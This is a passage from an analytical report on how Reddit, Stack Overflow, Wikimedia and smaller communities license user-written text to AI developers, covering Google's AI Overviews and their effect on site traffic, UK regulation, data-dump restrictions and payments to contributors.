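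The threat is more serious if the new text would also draw users away from the platform. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content company and an AI developer that compete for the same users. The company decides what fraction of its data to share, and the developer then decides how much to buy from experts. A user goes to the content company only if the developer has not obtained the relevant item from either source.

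In the paper's main example, all the users together are worth 1 to whichever side serves them, and a complete set of expert data costs 0.32. If the company shares nothing, the developer buys the complete set, attracts every user and makes 0.68, leaving the company with nothing.

If the company shares 68% of its data, the developer attracts 68% of users without hiring anyone. Expert data could then win over only the remaining 32%, which would bring in no more than the data costs, so the developer doesn't acquire any and the company keeps those users. In the example, the company also pays the developer 0.1 per unit to take the data, or 0.068 in total. The company ends up with 0.252 instead of nothing, and the developer with 0.748 instead of 0.68.

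The company would pay a competitor to take its own work because its outside option, making no deal, would leave it worse off. In the pricing formula, k would therefore be negative.

Taitler and colleagues fix the price in advance and do not explain how the two sides would arrive at it. They also assume that the developer must accept whatever data the company offers. If it could refuse, the developer in the main version of the model would never pay for the data, because buying from experts would leave it at least as well off. The model also limits the total amount of data the developer can hold, but this does not affect the example, because at 68% the developer has no reason to buy more.

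The result depends much more on how easily experts can replace the company's data. In an extended version, Taitler and colleagues vary the overlap between the two sources, where 1 is complete overlap. At an overlap of 0.8 and the same cost of experts, the company could share 85% of its data for 0.19 per unit, and both sides would be better off than without a deal. A company can therefore expect to be paid if its data adds something that experts cannot supply.

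Paid experts could replace some community text quite cheaply. At $20 per reply, Google's $60 million a year would buy three million replies, probably more than enough to cover questions about boilers. Experts would have more trouble with a printer that broke after yesterday's update, because people who own that printer may be the first to find a solution.

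## Search traffic and Google's bargaining position

Reddit loses little more than the fee if it fails to agree on a licence with a developer that has no search engine, but if it fails to agree with Google, it could also lose readers. Someone whose boiler keeps losing pressure is more likely to start with a search engine than with a heating forum. Google can show that person a link to a heating engineer's reply on Reddit, which gives Reddit a visitor and a chance to sell advertising. Google can also use the reply in an AI Overview, a summary it usually places above the links, and the person may then never visit Reddit.

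Google therefore buys community text, sends readers to it and publishes AI answers that can replace a visit. Until mid-2026 a website could not easily stay in Google's search results while keeping its text out of those answers, because Google used the pages it collected for search in its AI features too. The final decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), lists websites' lack of choice among the regulator's main concerns. In the pricing model, this lack of choice worsened a platform's outside option, because refusing AI use could also mean losing search visitors.

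### Four choices and their costs

A platform can license its text to Google, withhold it from AI answers only, leave Google Search altogether or put its pages behind a login.

| Choice | Licence fee | Visitors from Google | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| License the text | Google pays | Links continue, but AI answers replace some visits | Shrinks with the replaced visits |
| Withhold it from AI answers only | Google has less to pay for, though it may still want training rights | Ordinary links continue, links inside AI answers stop | Changes little if other sites supply the same answers |
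| Leave Google Search too | Still possible through a private feed | Almost all stop | Lost on nearly all search visitors |
| Require a login | Still possible through a private feed | Probably fall sharply | Fewer readers, but better-targeted advertisements |

The visitors Google sends to Reddit are probably worth more to it than the fee Google pays. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, and people who log in or use its app account for more than 80% of what it earns from its audience, according to Rijo. Logged-out visitors to the website therefore brought in at most about $170 million. Google's reported fee comes to $15 million a quarter. If the true figure for logged-out visitors is near that limit, losing a tenth of that revenue would cost Reddit more than losing the fee. The comparison is rough, because some logged-out readers don't come from Google and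 some logged-in users do.

### Which controls separate links from AI answers

Google offers website owners several controls, which cover different uses of their pages:

- A "noindex" instruction removes a page from Google Search completely.
- Snippet controls limit the preview text beneath a link. They also apply to AI Overviews, as Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* explains, so a site that uses them to stay out of the summaries loses its ordinary previews too.
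- Google-Extended withholds text from the training of Google's Gemini models and from AI answers outside Search, such as those in the Gemini assistant.
- The Search generative AI control removes a site's text and links from AI Overviews and from AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, but leaves its ordinary links in place.

Google began testing the last of these with some UK websites in June 2026 and had extended it to all websites worldwide by 31 August, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Sites are still included by default. Google promises on its help page, *Search generative AI control*, that opting out will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search.

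A platform can now keep its search links while refusing to supply AI answers, but Google may still use the site's pages to improve Search as a whole, for example to help its systems understand the language of queries. The owner must also use Google-Extended to limit training. Opting out may also have side effects that Google has not described. Search Engine Journal quotes an analyst who expects publishers that opt out to disappear from the "Top Stories" news boxes that Google now places inside some AI Overviews. Google has not confirmed this, and the loss would matter more to newspapers than to forums.

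A site owner can apply the new control to one section, so Reddit could exclude its heating forum and leave the others in. As with robots.txt, the owner makes this choice, not the engineer who wrote the boiler reply.

### A field experiment on AI Overviews

Website owners had complained that AI Overviews took their visitors, but comparisons of traffic before and after the launch could not rule out other causes. Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomised experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant installed a Chrome desktop extension that recorded their searches for two weeks.

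The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid AI Overviews from 374 and sent the other 295 to AI Mode. When it hid an overview, it moved the results up to fill the gap. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

These two groups made 70,132 searches, about 42% of which triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 average for people who did not see it. The share of searches with no such click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. The two groups behaved much alike on searches that triggered no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference.

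People did not search more often when they had overviews, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Across all searches, including those without an overview, people using ordinary Google made 0.52 clicks to outside websites per search, while people with overviews hidden made 0.64. Websites therefore lost nearly a fifth of these clicks. Clicks on advertisements did not measurably change, although Agarwal and Sen had too little data to detect a small effect. Google may therefore be able to answer more questions itself without losing advertising income.

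Almost the entire effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews further down made no difference to clicks. This does not prove that moving overviews down would restore traffic, because Google may place them lower for different kinds of questions.

A revised version of the paper, which PPC Land dates to 17 June 2026, reports a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without a click. In a ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks.

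The results for AI Mode are less reliable, because many people assigned to it removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 on ordinary Google. The true gap may be larger, since a whole AI Mode conversation counts as one search.

The experiment covered desktop computers only and averaged over all kinds of websites, so the effect on Reddit could be larger or smaller. It also removed the overviews completely, which no website can do by opting out. Suppose a heating forum would get 100 visits a month from a set of searches if Google showed no overviews. With overviews, the average reduction would leave it with about 60, including roughly 5 from links inside them. If the forum opts out and Google writes the same summaries from other sites, it gets about 55. It would return to 100 only if Google stopped showing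 the summaries, which might require every forum with similar answers to opt out. Overlap between forums therefore weakens an opt-out for the same reason it lowers the price of a licence.

### Google's account of traffic and quality

Google says that its AI features help people find websites. Its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* states that people "are more satisfied with Search, and they are searching more often". It reports that AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than a billion, and says that Google has added more links within the answers and previews of the linked sites.

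The experiment supports neither the claim about satisfaction nor the one about how often people search. People with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, quality and ease of finding information. These ratings could miss a small benefit, such as a few seconds saved per search, and two weeks may be too short for people to change their search habits.

Google has also said that visits from pages with AI Overviews are higher quality, meaning people stay longer on the sites they open. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long visitors stayed or how quickly they left.

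An earlier Pew Research Center study, published in 2025, found that overviews cut visits to other sites by nearly half. Google called the study's method flawed and its sample of searches unrepresentative, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* (2026). Google said in August 2025 that the total clicks it sent to websites had been roughly stable over the previous year. That could be true even if overviews reduce clicks, because the total also depends on how many searches people make. Some sites could also lose many clicks while the total stays stable. The experiment is harder to dismiss than Pew's study because it randomly assigned people to the two versions and recorded their own searches.

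### Reddit's dispute with Google in 2026

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit's executives were reconsidering its licence with Google, which was approaching renewal. StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) says they were doing so because Reddit was losing visitors to AI Overviews. Reddit's shares fell 5.9% before the market opened on 22 July. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) described reports that Reddit would not extend the deal. The claim that Reddit was only considering ending the licence is better supported, because PYMNTS also describes the *Journal*'s report that way and Reddit's executives continued to speak of talks.

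On 30 July Reddit reported that its revenue had risen 61% in a year and forecast more growth than analysts expected, but it announced no new licence. The next day its shares fell 21%, their largest one-day drop since the company went public in 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Licensing brought in at most about 5% of Reddit's revenue, so investors had evidently expected much more from future deals. Some were probably also worried about readership, since analysts on the earnings call pressed Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, about growth in the United States and traffic from Google.

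Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said the company was talking to its partners and wanted chatbots that use its posts to name Reddit and direct people there. Huffman compared AI Overviews unfavourably with Google's traditional list of ten links, which he said had "driven tremendous value and growth" for websites. Reddit was in effect asking Google for visitors as part of its compensation, and few other developers can supply them in large numbers.

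By October, Google was sending Reddit fewer visitors. Reddit told shareholders on 29 October that visits from search engines had fallen by an average of more than one million a week that month. If this continued, its daily users could fall from 130 million by a low-double-digit percentage, or at least 13 million, in the fourth quarter. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports that the decline was worst among logged-out visitors but had also reached logged-in users and the app. Daily users in the United States were already down 5% from the second quarter.

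Huffman's leading explanation for the October decline was Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. He said that, to his knowledge, AI Mode sends no visitors to Reddit or any other site. He also mentioned that Google had lowered the ranking of machine-translated pages, which would mainly affect Reddit outside the United States. Reddit did not estimate how much each factor had contributed. The experiment makes his explanation plausible, but AI Overviews had existed since 2024, and Reddit's audience had grown for most of that time. If Google's AI features caused the decline, it was probably because Google had expanded them, as it announced in May 2026.

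Reddit also announced that it would test a login-only version of the site in one or more countries outside the United States before the end of the year. The results will help it decide whether to introduce the change worldwide. According to EconoTimes, the expected benefits include better recommendations, better-targeted advertising and more control over access to Reddit's data, and the risks include a smaller audience. Testing abroad limits the damage if readers leave, since Reddit earns only about a fifth of its revenue there.

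The advertising figures suggest that Reddit depends less on Google than its visitor numbers imply. Advertising revenue rose 54% in the third quarter even though daily users did not grow from the second quarter. Logged-in users and app users continued to increase. But if Reddit loses search visitors in 2026, fewer new people may discover the site, which could reduce the number of regular users, and therefore advertising, in later years.

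Google's dependence on Reddit is harder to measure. AI Overviews cite Reddit heavily, but how often they cite it does not show how much worse the answers would be without it. StockStory suggests that Google also has reason to sign to keep Reddit's posts away from competitors. A non-exclusive licence cannot do that, and OpenAI already has one.

Falling traffic also weakens Google's position in one respect, because a platform that gets less traffic from Search has less to lose by refusing Google's terms. Suppose Google sends a platform visitors worth 100 a year in advertising and pays it a licence fee of 20. Leaving both Search and the licence would cost the platform 120. If AI answers reduce those visitors' value to 40, leaving would cost 60. The platform is worse off, but a login requirement that once looked too expensive may become worth trying.

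### The UK's rules for Google

The CMA has gone furthest in trying to separate search from AI use. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on Google's conduct. It issued the first rules, which concern publishers, on 3 June 2026. They define a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so they cover forums and wikis as well as newspapers.

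Google must let publishers opt out of having their pages used to train its AI models and ground the models' answers, inside and outside Search. It may not penalise them in ordinary results for opting out, in the UK or elsewhere. It must also take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly, tell publishers how often people see and click their links in AI features, and label the resulting visits so that publishers can judge their quality.

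Most of the CMA's rules for Google took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has another three months to let publishers exclude individual pages, according to the CMA's summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The rules apply only to answers shown to people in the UK, although Google has chosen to offer its main control worldwide.

Many publishers had asked the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. A site could then allow one, block the other and see for itself which was visiting. Google called this an extreme remedy. The CMA concluded that separate crawlers would work about as well as better controls but cost more, and that it would have to monitor Google's internal use of the text either way.

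Google also objected to some of the controls, warning that publishers could "free-ride" by allowing their text in AI answers, which bring some traffic, while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require Google to offer publishers separate choices about training and grounding for AI products outside Search, because it saw no evidence that this was needed to meet its aims.

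The rules still let Google use some community text from sites that have opted out. Google may not pay someone else to scrape those sites, but it may take the same text from open datasets, which contain a great deal of Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. It also does not have to remove text it added to a model before a site opted out.

The rules do not require Google to pay anyone. The CMA expects the right to refuse to put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals". Some publishers replied that they could not risk disappearing from the most prominent part of the results page, and asked for rules on fair payment. The CMA said it would bring forward further work on this if needed. The publishers' case is strong where a site's text is easy to replace, because Google loses little when such a site opts out. The right to refuse is more useful to a platform whose posts Google cannot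 find elsewhere.

### Cases in the EU and the United States

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in 2025 into Google's use of publishers' content for AI and of YouTube creators' videos for training. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says officials were concerned that publishers had no way to keep their text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google's new opt-out control may answer part of the complaint about Search, but it does not settle whether Google broke the law before offering it or should have paid.

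In the United States, private companies have brought the main cases. Chegg, the homework-help company, sued Google in a federal court in Washington in February 2025, and Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, followed in September. Both allege that Google uses its dominance in search to make publishers supply text for AI answers that compete with them. Agarwal and Sen cite a 2026 paper in which Madhavi Singh and Fiona Scott Morton set out a similar case under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Singh and Scott Morton treat Google as a dominant buyer of web content as well as a dominant search engine.

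The experiment would help such plaintiffs show that AI Overviews reduce visits to websites, but they would still have to define the market and prove that Google's conduct unlawfully excluded competition. Agarwal and Sen say that their results do not establish an antitrust violation.

In 2025, some Reddit shareholders sued the company, alleging that it had played down the effect of Google's AI features on its traffic.

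## Which platforms and communities gain bargaining power

Reddit can credibly threaten to leave Google because it has a huge supply of new posts and earns most of its money from advertising. Most sites that host community text are in a weaker position. A platform's bargaining power depends on five conditions:

- It controls access to the text, so copying without its consent is slow, expensive or legally risky.
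- The text is hard to replace with other sites, free datasets or paid experts.
- Users keep writing new text, which gives a developer a reason to renew.
- The platform is large enough for a fee to repay the cost of negotiating and, if necessary, suing.
- Its income does not depend on the buyer, so it can afford to wait or refuse.

In the pricing formula, controlling access to the text raises L, the developer's cost of copying without a licence. A steady flow of new text also raises L, because a developer cannot already have a copy of it. Text that is hard to replace has a higher marginal value, m. Independent income raises the platform's bargaining strength, b.

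The formula leaves out a platform's size, which matters because a contract costs roughly the same to negotiate however many posts it covers. At the rate per post that Google reportedly pays Reddit, a heating forum with a million posts would earn about $3,500 a year, enough for a few hours of a lawyer's time.

Strength on one condition often cannot make up for weakness on another. A developer pays no more than the smaller of m and L, so it will pay little for text that it can easily copy, even if the text is unique, or that it can find elsewhere, even if the platform guards it well.

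### Stack Overflow's data business

Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says controlling access to the site's text helped the company build its licensing business. In The Verge's *Stack Overflow users don’t trust AI. They’re using it anyway* (2025), he says the company noticed AI labs using its text and "put up a whole bunch of anti-scrapers", and many of the labs then called to ask for formal access. He says it now has agreements with every AI lab and large cloud company "that you can think of". Chandrasekar is describing his own company's sales, and the customers he named to ITPro, in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026), were Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft.

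*Stack Overflow is remaking itself into an AI data provider* reports that the labs pay a blanket fee to train on the public text, and quotes Chandrasekar calling the deals "very similar to the Reddit deals". Smaller buyers can get the text through a marketplace run by the data company Snowflake. Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange knowledge is for everyone and now available on Snowflake Marketplace* (2025) says the offer includes about 150 other sites in the Stack Exchange network. Many of those communities would be too small to sell their text on their own.

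Stack Overflow had revenue of $115 million and a trading loss of $22 million in the year to March 2025, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Oh's *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* reports that revenue had roughly doubled since ChatGPT launched in 2022. The company does not give a figure for licensing, but Chandrasekar's description of its businesses implies a range. The largest is Stack Internal, a private version of the site that 25,000 companies use to share knowledge among their staff. Licensing is second, and advertising is the smallest at about 20% of revenue. Licensing must therefore bring in between 20% and 40%. If those shares also held in the year to March 2025, licensing would have brought in $23 million to $46 million, compared with the $120 million to $130 million a year that Google and OpenAI reportedly pay Reddit.

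Stack Overflow's owner, the Dutch technology group Prosus, reports its results together with those of GoodHabitz, an online training company. Prosus' *Summary from the annual report* (2026) puts their joint revenue at $189 million in the year to March 2026, up 11%, mostly because of Stack Overflow. Both companies became profitable. Prosus still wrote down its businesses by $482 million, mainly because generative AI had left these two short of its original expectations. It had bought Stack Overflow for $1.8 billion in 2021 and, according to The Citizen, had already written off 68% of the price. Licensing has helped Stack Overflow survive but has recovered only a small part of Prosus' losses.

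### Limits on the free copies

Stack Overflow's biggest weakness in bargaining is that anyone can still get its old answers for free. For years the company posted a data dump, a complete copy of its users' public contributions, on the Internet Archive every quarter. It withheld the June 2023 dump, telling users it had stopped "until we could put guardrails in place", DevClass reported.

In July 2024 Stack Exchange ended its arrangement with the Internet Archive and moved its data dumps to its own sites, behind a login. heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI and the rest of the world* reports that people who download a dump must now agree not to use it to train a large language model. A commenter on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network itself, calculated that a full copy would require 364 separate download forms. The company has also announced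 four new restrictions on automated access.

Users objected that the Creative Commons licence forbids adding such restrictions. The company might reply that its terms of service give it separate rights in the text. The new condition is weak in any case, because the only stated penalty for passing a dump to an AI developer is losing access to future dumps.

Volunteers download Stack Exchange's data dumps and republish them. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) offers about 92 gigabytes of compressed text from the whole network, free and without a login. Another copy, *Stack Exchange data dump*, runs to the end of March 2026 and is on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. The volunteers say the company began putting watermarks and false data into the dumps in mid-2025, though apparently not into the December one. If they are right,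 developers have another reason to pay for a clean copy, but the volunteers have published a list that helps people filter out the planted material.

Stack Overflow also tries to keep customers paying for access to its archive. Its blog post *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes licences as subscriptions and says that when access ends, partners "must retrain models without the data". Retraining a large model is expensive, so such a term would discourage customers from leaving. But it binds only developers that have signed a contract. A developer that instead trained on a free data dump may owe Stack Overflow nothing if training is fair use.

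Buyers may still prefer a licence. In its post, Stack Overflow promises lower legal risk, faster and better-organised data, and a trusted brand. An AI developer also needs the paid feed if it wants answers from this week. But users now ask only a few thousand questions a month, down from more than 200,000 at the peak, so Stack Overflow has much less new text to sell.

The text may also be easier to replace than it used to be. Chandrasekar told MLOps Community, in *AI Changed Stack Overflow for the Better* (2025), that an open-source model gave 30% to 40% more accurate answers after further training on the company's data. That does not show how much a licence would add for a developer that already has the old dumps. Programmers also discuss faults elsewhere. One told ITPro that when he leaves Google's AI summary for another site, he usually goes to GitHub, where software maintainers answer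 questions about their projects. Microsoft owns GitHub, so one of Stack Overflow's customers controls an important substitute. Programmers' questions to a chatbot may also give its developer useful text that Stack Overflow does not receive.

Stack Overflow is looking for new sources of text. In October 2026 it described a trial service in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, share solutions and check one another's work. In the same announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company said that programmers now ask more advanced questions and visit the site to check answers from AI. AI developers might pay for a record of which solutions worked, even if models wrote the solutions. But users would need to let their agents publish what they learned, and an AI company could collect much of the same information from its own agents.

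### What Wikimedia's customers buy

Wikipedia's licence already lets developers copy its articles, so companies that pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, are paying for speed, structure and reliability. Google pays for the service, and TechInformed reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have joined it.

The service can send a customer the latest version of an article on request, a copy of each language edition that is updated hourly, or a live stream of edits. If a minister resigns and an editor updates the article, a developer with the live stream can correct its chatbot's answer almost at once, while one that scrapes Wikipedia would have to keep reloading pages to find out which had changed. *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* points out that requesting the data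 through an API is much faster than crawling the web.

The price can't rise far above what it would cost a developer to do this work itself. If a developer could keep its own copy of Wikipedia up to date for $2 million a year in engineers and servers, it would have little reason to pay more than that for the same service, even if the text were worth hundreds of millions to its products. Wikipedia is one of the hardest sources to replace, but its open licence prevents the Wikimedia Foundation from charging for most of that value.

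Wikimedia Enterprise earned $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, two and a half times as much as the year before, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Enterprise financial report fiscal year 2024–2025*. The $8.3 million is about a seventh of what Google alone reportedly pays Reddit each year. The service cost $4.4 million to run, leaving $3.9 million. Its revenue was 4% of the Foundation's total, which implies a total of about $200 million. Most of the rest came from donations. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, carried the Foundation's announcement that its total revenue was a record.

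The Foundation also bears the cost of automated traffic. In an April 2025 post cited by TechInformed, it reported that demand for bandwidth to deliver images and other media had risen 50% since January 2024. Most of the increase came from programs scraping Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's media library. Bots caused at least 65% of the traffic that used the most resources, although they made up a smaller share of page views. People often read popular articles, which the Foundation can serve cheaply from copies stored near readers, while bots also request obscure pages that its main data centres have to supply.

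The Foundation can discourage this without changing its licence. Permission to copy an article does not include unlimited use of the Foundation's servers, and *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Foundation is slowing down certain scrapers. That makes the paid service more attractive. The Foundation also saves money when a customer replaces scraping with an efficient feed, so it could gain even from a low fee. But the savings may be limited if customers pay for articles and keep scraping images.

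Donations let the Foundation turn down any one customer without much financial risk. But donations depend on readers, and page views fell about 8% in a year as people got answers from search engines, social media and AI tools. A July 2026 study by the research group Open Future and the Swiss association Wikimedia CH argues that AI is breaking the cycle that sustained Wikipedia. *Τα «σκοτεινά κοινά»* (2026), ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ's Greek summary of the study, explains that search engines used to bring readers to volunteers' articles, and a few of those readers became editors or donors. Google could therefore weaken the Foundation's independence by sending Wikipedia fewer readers, even if it kept paying for Enterprise.

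The Wikimedia Foundation's plan for 2026–27 calls for reuse "that drives value back to Wikipedia, not just traffic away". That could mean clear links and invitations to edit, as well as fees. The Foundation also plans to increase income from Enterprise, its paid service, and protect its systems better against bots. It can require Enterprise customers to link to Wikipedia, but a company that refuses can go back to the free text.

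### Small forums, fan fiction and federated networks

Smaller sites can often block developers but seldom get them to pay. In July 2024 iFixit, which publishes repair guides and answers from its users, complained that Anthropic's crawler had visited the site nearly a million times in 24 hours, 404 Media reported. iFixit's chief executive, Kyle Wiens, publicly invited Anthropic to discuss a licence. The crawler stopped after iFixit added it to its robots.txt file. iFixit's text may be hard to replace for someone repairing an unusual machine, but for most developers it is a small part of a very large corpus.

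The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own on donations, does not want to sell the site's stories. In December 2022, after learning that the public web archive Common Crawl already contained them, it asked Common Crawl to stop collecting the site. In 2025 someone posted a dataset of about 12.6 million works from the site on Hugging Face, which disabled it after the nonprofit sent a copyright notice.

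The site has independent income, millions of stories and a steady supply of new ones. It could probably make a developer an offer, but many of its writers object to AI training at any price. For them, bargaining power means being able to refuse. A copyright notice can get a public dataset removed, but it does little against a developer that scrapes the site and never publishes its copy. Writers can restrict their stories to logged-in users, which makes scraping harder, but they also lose casual readers.

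Control is weakest on federated networks, where separately run servers exchange posts. In June 2025 mastodon.social, the largest server on the Mastodon network, announced new terms that forbid scraping its site to train AI models. But other servers receive copies of many of its users' posts and set their own terms, so a developer could collect those posts from whichever server has the weakest protection. Anyone who wanted to sell exclusive access to the network would need the agreement of thousands of administrators.

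Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol, publishes a live stream of all its public posts so anyone can build apps with them. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face used the stream to make a dataset of one million posts. He removed it after Bluesky's users objected, but other people soon published larger ones. The objections influenced one person with a public reputation to protect but had little effect on strangers who didn't share his concern. Bluesky could close the stream to gain control over access, but that would break the independent apps that are one of the network's main attractions.

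A larger host sometimes licenses small communities' text to AI developers. Tumblr and WordPress, which appear in the survey of deals by Jia and colleagues, host many separate blogs and fan communities. The host has the size and technical control that an individual blogger lacks, which can make a community's text saleable. But the host also chooses the buyer and negotiates the price, so the community may have no say in the sale. The roughly 150 smaller sites in the Stack Exchange network are in the same position.

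### A platform's power and its community's power

Stack Overflow's dispute over data dumps shows that a platform and its contributors can want different things. Each free dump weakens the company's bargaining position with AI developers. But the dumps protect contributors, who could use the old questions and answers to start a new site if the company closed the existing one or ran it badly. Limiting the dumps therefore gives the company some power over AI developers and also makes it harder for its community to leave.

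Volunteers who republish the dumps preserve that option, but they also help AI developers avoid paying. This is a reasonable choice for people who would receive no part of the fee. Stack Overflow says it invests licensing revenue in the platform and requires its partners to credit contributors. Both can benefit the people who wrote the answers, but contributors do not decide how the company spends the money. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reports that Stack Overflow punished some contributors who tried to erase their posts in protest.

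Contributors' bargaining power comes mainly from their future work. An AI developer may need answers about software that does not exist yet, and the platform company can't supply them if the experts stop writing. Others can often answer the same questions, so contributors would have to act together. They would also have to stop doing something many of them enjoy, with no guarantee that the company would share its income if they came back.

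Wikipedia's editors have more influence over their platform. They write most of the site's editorial rules, and because its text and software are openly licensed, they could copy the encyclopedia to another host. The possibility that they might leave gives the Wikimedia Foundation a reason to listen to them. It does not help them charge AI developers, who have the same right to copy the articles.

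The table compares these sites on the five conditions. The ratings are rough judgements.

| | Control of access | Hard to replace | New text | Size | Income independent of buyers | What members gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Fairly strong, though scrapers can copy snippets from Google | Fairly hard | Very large flow | Large | High, but Google supplies many readers | No payment |
| Stack Overflow | Weak for old answers, stronger for new ones | Easier than before | Small flow | Medium | Moderate, with 20% to 40% from licensing | Credit and site features, no payment |
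| Wikimedia | Can slow scrapers but not forbid copying | Very hard | Steady flow | Large | High, but donations depend on readers | Influence over the site, no payment |
| Archive of Our Own | Partial | Hard for fan fiction | Steady flow | Medium | High | Some ability to refuse |
| Federated networks | Very weak | Varies | Steady flow | Split among many servers | Varies by server | Freedom to move, little control over copying |
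| Small independent forums | Can block crawlers that identify themselves | Hard only in specialist subjects | Small flow | Too small for most deals | Varies | Usually more say in how the site is run |

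## What the people who wrote the text receive

Reddit, Stack Overflow and Wikimedia do not pay contributors from their licensing income, and such payments are also rare in the rest of the market. Only 6 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected mention any revenue share. The amount is public for just one of the six, in which HarperCollins's authors receive $2,500 per book. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found a higher proportion among the major deals they examined, with 7 of 24 paying creators, but News Corp's journalists and Wiley's researchers got nothing.

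Both counts are rough. The six deals that Jia and colleagues list include Perplexity's arrangement with news publishers, which pays companies and not reporters, but leave out *Le Monde*, which shares its fees with reporters. The only sellers of user-generated content that they record as sharing revenue are voice actors and musicians, not forums.

### Why some creators are paid

HarperCollins splits its fee equally with the author. Authors generally hold the training rights to their books, so a publisher may have nothing to sell until they agree. A book has a named author and a publisher that already pays the author royalties. Reddit doesn't need to make its users a similar offer, because its user terms let it pass their posts on.

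*Le Monde* gives its staff journalists 25% of its licensing revenue from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta as a yearly bonus, according to *Le Monde CEO urges publishers to sign AI partnerships to stay competitive* (Brooker, 2026). The newspaper has not published the amount. If the three deals brought in €4 million a year, the journalists' share would be €1 million, or about €1,750 for each of the newsroom's 570 staff.

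Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit this share to union leverage, but French law also helped. *Some French publishers are giving AI revenue directly to journalists* explains that licensing deals in France commonly rely on neighbouring rights. These rights let press publishers control the online reuse of their articles, and the EU directive behind them entitles journalists to an appropriate share of the income. French unions could therefore negotiate over money that their members already had a legal right to share. Some other French agreements pay each journalist a fixed sum of several hundred euros a year. In the United States, most newsroom unions have never seen the terms of their employers' AI deals.

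The closest example to community text comes from Automattic, which hosts blogs on WordPress. The blog post *Perplexity is cutting checks to publishers following plagiarism accusations* reports that Automattic will share what it earns from Perplexity with customers of its hosted service, but leaves unclear whether this includes people with free blogs. A blog usually has one owner, whom the host can pay if a chatbot uses an article, whereas a forum thread may have forty writers, most known only by a username.

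### What Reddit could pay each user

Reddit's revenue from sources other than advertising was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, or $192 million a year at that rate. Divided among the 130.3 million daily users that Rijo reports, that is about $1.50 each per year. This overstates what users could receive from licensing, because some of the revenue comes from other sources and the calculation assumes Reddit would keep none of it. Reddit had 514.6 million weekly users in the second quarter, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*, and the same revenue divided among them would be 37 cents each per year.

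These averages include many users who only read, so a writer would receive a different amount. If one daily user in ten wrote posts and Reddit paid only them, each would get about $15 a year. If Reddit instead paid by the post, $192 million would come to at most 1.1 cents for each post and comment on the site, and a heating engineer with 500 comments would earn less than $6 a year.

Sums this small make equal individual payments impractical. Reddit would have to identify people who now use pseudonyms, handle their tax forms and pay a fee on each transfer, which could cost more than the payment itself. A flat rate would also reward people for posting more, so someone who used a chatbot to write a million comments would earn about $11,000 a year unless Reddit caught them.

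But if Reddit divided the $192 million unequally, it could pay $1,920 a year to each of the 100,000 people whose posts were most useful, or fund grants that communities applied for together. The low average also reflects the price Reddit negotiated, which may be far below what the text is worth to Google and OpenAI. A contributor who believes that Reddit is selling their work unfairly has the same complaint whether their share is $1.50 or $150.

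Platforms can answer that contributors already receive free hosting and moderation tools, which licensing helps to fund. Jia and colleagues suggest that users might still deserve separate compensation when a company uses their data for something beyond the service.

The funding argument looks weak in Reddit's case, because the company could have paid for hosting and moderation tools without its licensing income. Its gross margin was 91.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so the direct costs of providing its service were about $76 million. Advertising brought in eleven times as much. After all its other expenses, including engineers, Reddit made a net profit of $283 million, almost six times its entire non-advertising revenue.

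The argument is stronger for Stack Overflow, which was losing money until recently. Without licensing, the company would have had to cut costs or find the money elsewhere, and contributors might have lost features they use. This is a good reason to spend the licensing income on the site, but contributors could still have a say in how the company spends it.

### Dividing a fee by contribution

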